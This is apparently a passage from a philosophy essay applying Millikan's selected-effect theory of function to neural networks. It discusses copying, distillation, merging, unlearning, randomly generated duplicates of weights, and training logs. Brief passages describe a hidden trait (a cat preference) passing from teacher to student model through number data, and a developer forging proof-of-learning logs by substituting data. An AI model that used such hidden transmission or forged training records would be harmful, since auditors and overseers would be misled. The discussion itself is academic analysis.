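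But the predictions also depend on how salient each feature is, which Brown and Young had to estimate from the behaviour of similar agents. A selected-effect theory can't tell us this, because salience concerns how a kind of network learns, not which outcomes were rewarded. We also can't assume that salience carries over from one experiment to another. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape in that experiment.

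## Networks with the same weights and different histories

The weights that training produces could also have come about in another way. Engineers regularly copy networks exactly, average the weights of two networks and set weights individually, and nobody can do the equivalent to an animal. If a network's functions and goals depend on its history, we need to know which of these operations pass that history on.

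### Copies, students, mixtures and edits

Suppose a company trains an agent to play the game with two doors, in which going left and pressing a button earns 10 points, and then copies the agent's weights to a thousand computers. None of the copies has earned a point. On Millikan's definition, each still has the function of getting the points, because it is a copy of an agent that got them and it exists partly because that agent did.

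If a thief copies the file because it plays well, the copy is just another generation of the network. Matthen holds in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* that a perfect counterfeit of the 1969 Plymouth Valiant, sold under that name, would not be a Valiant. A stolen network may likewise not count as the company's product, but its functions don't depend on the brand.

The reason for the copying can matter to whether the copy inherits a function. A backup program that duplicates every file each night would have copied the agent however badly it played. Still, the weights were there to copy because earlier versions of the agent succeeded, so the backup arguably exists partly because of those successes. If the program also copies an untrained network, that copy has no function to inherit.

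In distillation, engineers train a "student" network to match the outputs of a "teacher". *Circuit Distillation* (2025) points out that the student learns only from these outputs, not from how the teacher produces them. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) adds that a student may make the same predictions by a different mechanism. The earlier network, for example, had two inputs that were always 1, and its weights ended at 0.75 and 0.25. A student that starts with both weights at 0 and learns to match this network's output will end with both at 0.5, which gives the same total with a different split. If the first input is later 1 and the second is 0, the teacher will output 0.75 and the student 0.5. So the student could inherit the function of producing the right total, but any functions of its separate weights must come from its own training.

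Students can also inherit traits that have no function. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, who told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to favour cats. If nobody made the student for the sake of this preference, the preference has no function, like the redness of heart muscle. Cloud and colleagues' analysis suggested that the teacher and student might need to share starting weights for this to happen. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that they need not share starting weights, size or architecture, so a trait can pass between networks that have no weights in common.

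Engineers also merge models by averaging their weights. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models that people made from the language model Qwen 2.5-7B by further training, merging or both. Averaging can lose abilities that the parent models had. Suppose a network should return its input unchanged, and it multiplies the input by two weights in a row. One parent has weights of 1 and 1, and the other has −1 and −1, so both turn an input of 1 into an output of 1. Their average has weights of 0 and 0, so it always outputs 0. If the parents' weights are close together, such as 1.1 and 0.9 in one and 0.9 and 1.1 in the other, the average is 1 and 1. The merged network then turns an input of 1 into 1, which is slightly better than the 0.99 that each parent gives.

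The merged network that works has kept enough of its parents' structure to count as a kind of copy. The one that outputs 0 doesn't seem to be a copy of anything. But that network could still have a derived proper function, and Millikan stresses that a thing can have such a function even if it is too badly formed to perform it. If engineers use merging because it combines the abilities of good models, the network that outputs 0 has the derived function of doing what its parents did, and it is malfunctioning.

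An engineer can also edit a network directly. In machine unlearning, for example, developers try to remove the influence of particular training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes one method that records how each piece of data changed the weights and later subtracts those changes. The weights the engineer leaves alone keep their inherited functions, while the edit gets its function from the engineer's purpose, as a hammer gets its function from its maker's.

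It is less clear whether an edit can give a system a goal. Suppose the engineer changes the agent's estimate for the right-hand door from 1 to 20. The agent now goes right, because it chooses the door with the highest estimate, just as it did before the edit. On Butlin's instrumental view, however, the agent does not go right in pursuit of a goal, because learning does not explain why it goes right.

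### A file from a random number generator

Suppose a random number generator happens to produce the agent's exact weights. The resulting file behaves just as the trained one does, but it has no functions on Millikan's definition, because it is not a copy of anything and nothing with a function produced it for a purpose.

If each weight takes up 16 bits, the chance of randomly matching a billion weights is 1 in 2^16,000,000,000. A network with only two weights has about 4.3 billion possible combinations, so a computer that tried a million at random each second would need a little over an hour, on average, to hit a particular one. If the agent can only press the button or wait in the second room of the game, two coin tosses will produce its whole policy one time in four.

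Millikan answered the case of the accidental human double partly by saying that nothing remotely as complex has ever existed without the right history. That answer doesn't help with a policy of two choices, though it is also easy to believe that something so simple has no goals.

Whether the file has a history of selection also depends on how the engineers find it. If they run the generator until its output matches the trained file, the result depends on that file and is a copy of it. If they keep it because it scores well, they have selected it from among many candidates. It lacks a history of selection only if nobody picked it out for either reason. A reader commenting on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly points out that whoever specifies that Swampman's brain is coherent has already done some optimising.

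If the company discovers that a random file plays well and copies it for that reason, then on Millikan's definition the copies have the function of getting the points. The original file does not have that function, even though its weights are the same.

### The argument from identical behaviour

A trained network and a randomly generated one with the same weights give the same output for every input, or the same probabilities for each output if the program chooses partly at random. If goals require a history of selection, the trained network can still have a goal that the random one lacks. Two trained networks with identical weights could even have different goals, if different effects explain why each has those weights.

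A critic can object that such a difference is useless for prediction. Once we know a network's weights, its history adds nothing to what we can predict about its next output:

P(output | input, weights, history) = P(output | input, weights)

Any correct prediction about one file is therefore correct about the other. Matthen uses similar reasoning against Millikan's view of biological kinds. Benji the tiger has stripes because his parents had them, but his parents influenced his stripes through his genes. If someone had implanted the same genes in him, his parents' appearance would not have mattered.

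The equation applies to networks whose weights no longer change. Some training methods store information about earlier steps, so two networks with the same weights could diverge if training resumed. But that information is part of the system's present state, and an engineer could copy it too.

A defender should accept this. Brown and Young predicted agents' preferences from their training, but they could do so because similar training tends to produce similar weights. Someone who already knows a network's weights, or who can run it, doesn't need evidence about its training.

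The defender can reply that we want explanations as well as predictions. Matthen discusses Michael Devitt's distinction between structural explanations, which cite what a thing is like now, and historical ones, which cite how it came to be that way. Both agents go left because their estimates favour the left-hand door. The trained agent has those estimates because going left led to 10 points, whereas the random one has them by coincidence. A developer who wants to produce or avoid another such agent needs to know this. Repeating the training will probably produce a similar agent, but running the generator again almost certainly won't, unless the agent is very small. History can therefore support predictions about other networks even when it adds none about this one.

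Matthen also thinks that explanations based on present structure can't replace every historical one. He imagines a fish species in which males have red spots and females lack them and are less sensitive to red. Each fish's genes explain its own colour and eyesight, but we need the history of how males and females chose mates to explain why the sexes differ in this way.

History also affects what counts as an error. An image classifier gives some answer to every picture, even one of pure static, and a list of its answers does not show which of them matter. Millikan raises the same problem about a mouse, Amos, who is disposed to run from cats, though not underwater or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. She thinks we can say which conditions are normal for Amos only by looking at the conditions in which such dispositions helped earlier mice. Similarly, if a classifier's training included pandas but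 no static, we have reason to count a wrong answer about a panda as a failure and to disregard its answer about static. On Millikan's view, a random duplicate of the classifier could not make an error, although it would give the same answers.

It is hard to accept that the duplicate cannot make errors once somebody relies on it. If a hospital used it to read X-rays and it missed a tumour, the patient would be harmed as much as if the original had missed it. A defender of the selected-effect theory can reply that the hospital's purposes give the duplicate a derived function, so it has made an error. The two files would then differ only in that the original's answer would have been an error even without the hospital.

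The appeal to explanation is more convincing for functions than for goals. We mention the heart's function partly to explain why there are hearts, whereas we usually mention an agent's goal to explain what it is doing or will do next. The trained agent and its duplicate are exactly alike in what they do and will do.

### Traces of an earlier training order

In practice, networks with different histories usually have different weights, and some of the difference may remain after they come to behave alike. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained 20 pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with the same weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same sequence.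 In 16 of the pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and came within 0.2 percentage points of each other during the first 10,000 shared updates.

Mutlu then compared how two inner layers of each network responded to the same images. The "history score" is 1 minus the average similarity, so 0 means perfect agreement on this measure. The matched pairs averaged 0.139, and their outputs differed on roughly 3% of the images, so their behaviour was similar but not identical. In a separate experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.153 after 10,000 shared updates and 0.190 after 50,000. The difference was not fading, though five pairs are too few to show that it was growing.

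Neither network seemed to have lost information about the digits. Mutlu trained new, simple classifiers on each network's inner activity, using 500 examples of each digit, and the classifiers did almost equally well for both networks. Another experiment suggested that the traces last partly because units that output zero stop learning. Replacing these with units that keep a small response to negative input lowered the score after 50,000 updates from 0.155 to 0.115.

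This is a single-author preprint about one small kind of network. Mutlu also reports no pairs that differed only in something trivial, such as the order of examples within each group, so it is unclear how much of the score is due to the order of the groups.

If the result holds more widely, an investigator may be able to find signs of a network's training that do not show up in its accuracy. The result does not affect the argument about the random file, because the trained file and its duplicate are internally identical, whereas Mutlu's paired networks ended with different internal states and sometimes gave different answers.

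### Logs and fingerprints

Developers can record training as it happens, whereas nobody recorded which flies the frog's ancestors caught. Thudi and colleagues describe a log called a proof of learning, which contains saved versions of the weights, the data for each step and the settings. A verifier repeats a step and checks that the result is close to the next saved version, allowing for differences in how hardware rounds numbers.

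Even an exact match shows only that the logged data could have produced the step. In the earlier one-weight network, training on an input of 1 with a target of 1 moved the weight from 0.5 to 0.55. An input of 2 with a target of 1.25 would have given a gradient of (1 − 1.25) × 2 = −0.5 and moved the weight to 0.55 as well. The same holds for any example in which an input x has a target of 0.5x + 0.5/x. A dishonest developer could therefore replace one example with another in the log. Thudi and colleagues found that such substitutions were possible, with small errors, for standard models and datasets. They conclude that the weights alone do not determine which data a model was trained on.

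Substitutes are rare, however. In the example with one weight, they all lie on a single curve, so a data point picked at random would almost never be a substitute. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove a related result for larger models, under certain assumptions, in *The Measure of Deception*. If a substitute's gradient must be within ε of the original gradient, the set of possible substitutes shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of the data and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With d − r = 20, making ε ten times smaller shrinks this bound by a factor of 10 billion. A forger does not have to pick at random, but Dixit and colleagues argue that forged data would look unusual enough for an auditor to detect.

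Finished models provide some evidence of their ancestry. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parentage, and they try to infer it by comparing samples of weights. For one merged model, they recovered each parent's share to within 0.011 of the published figure. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) uses the probabilities that models give to texts, without access to the weights. A fine-tuned model inherits its parent's fit to the examples that the parent trained on, so the probabilities of those examples are evidence of which model came from which. A correct family tree still does not show what developers rewarded at each stage.

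Methods like these would also classify a random duplicate as a copy. That is sensible for a large network, because a coincidence is so unlikely. Millikan similarly treats a thing's present structure as a sign of its function, just as red litmus paper is a sign of acid but doesn't make something an acid. Structure is a much less reliable sign for the agent with two choices, because a quarter of policies made by tossing coins would match its policy.
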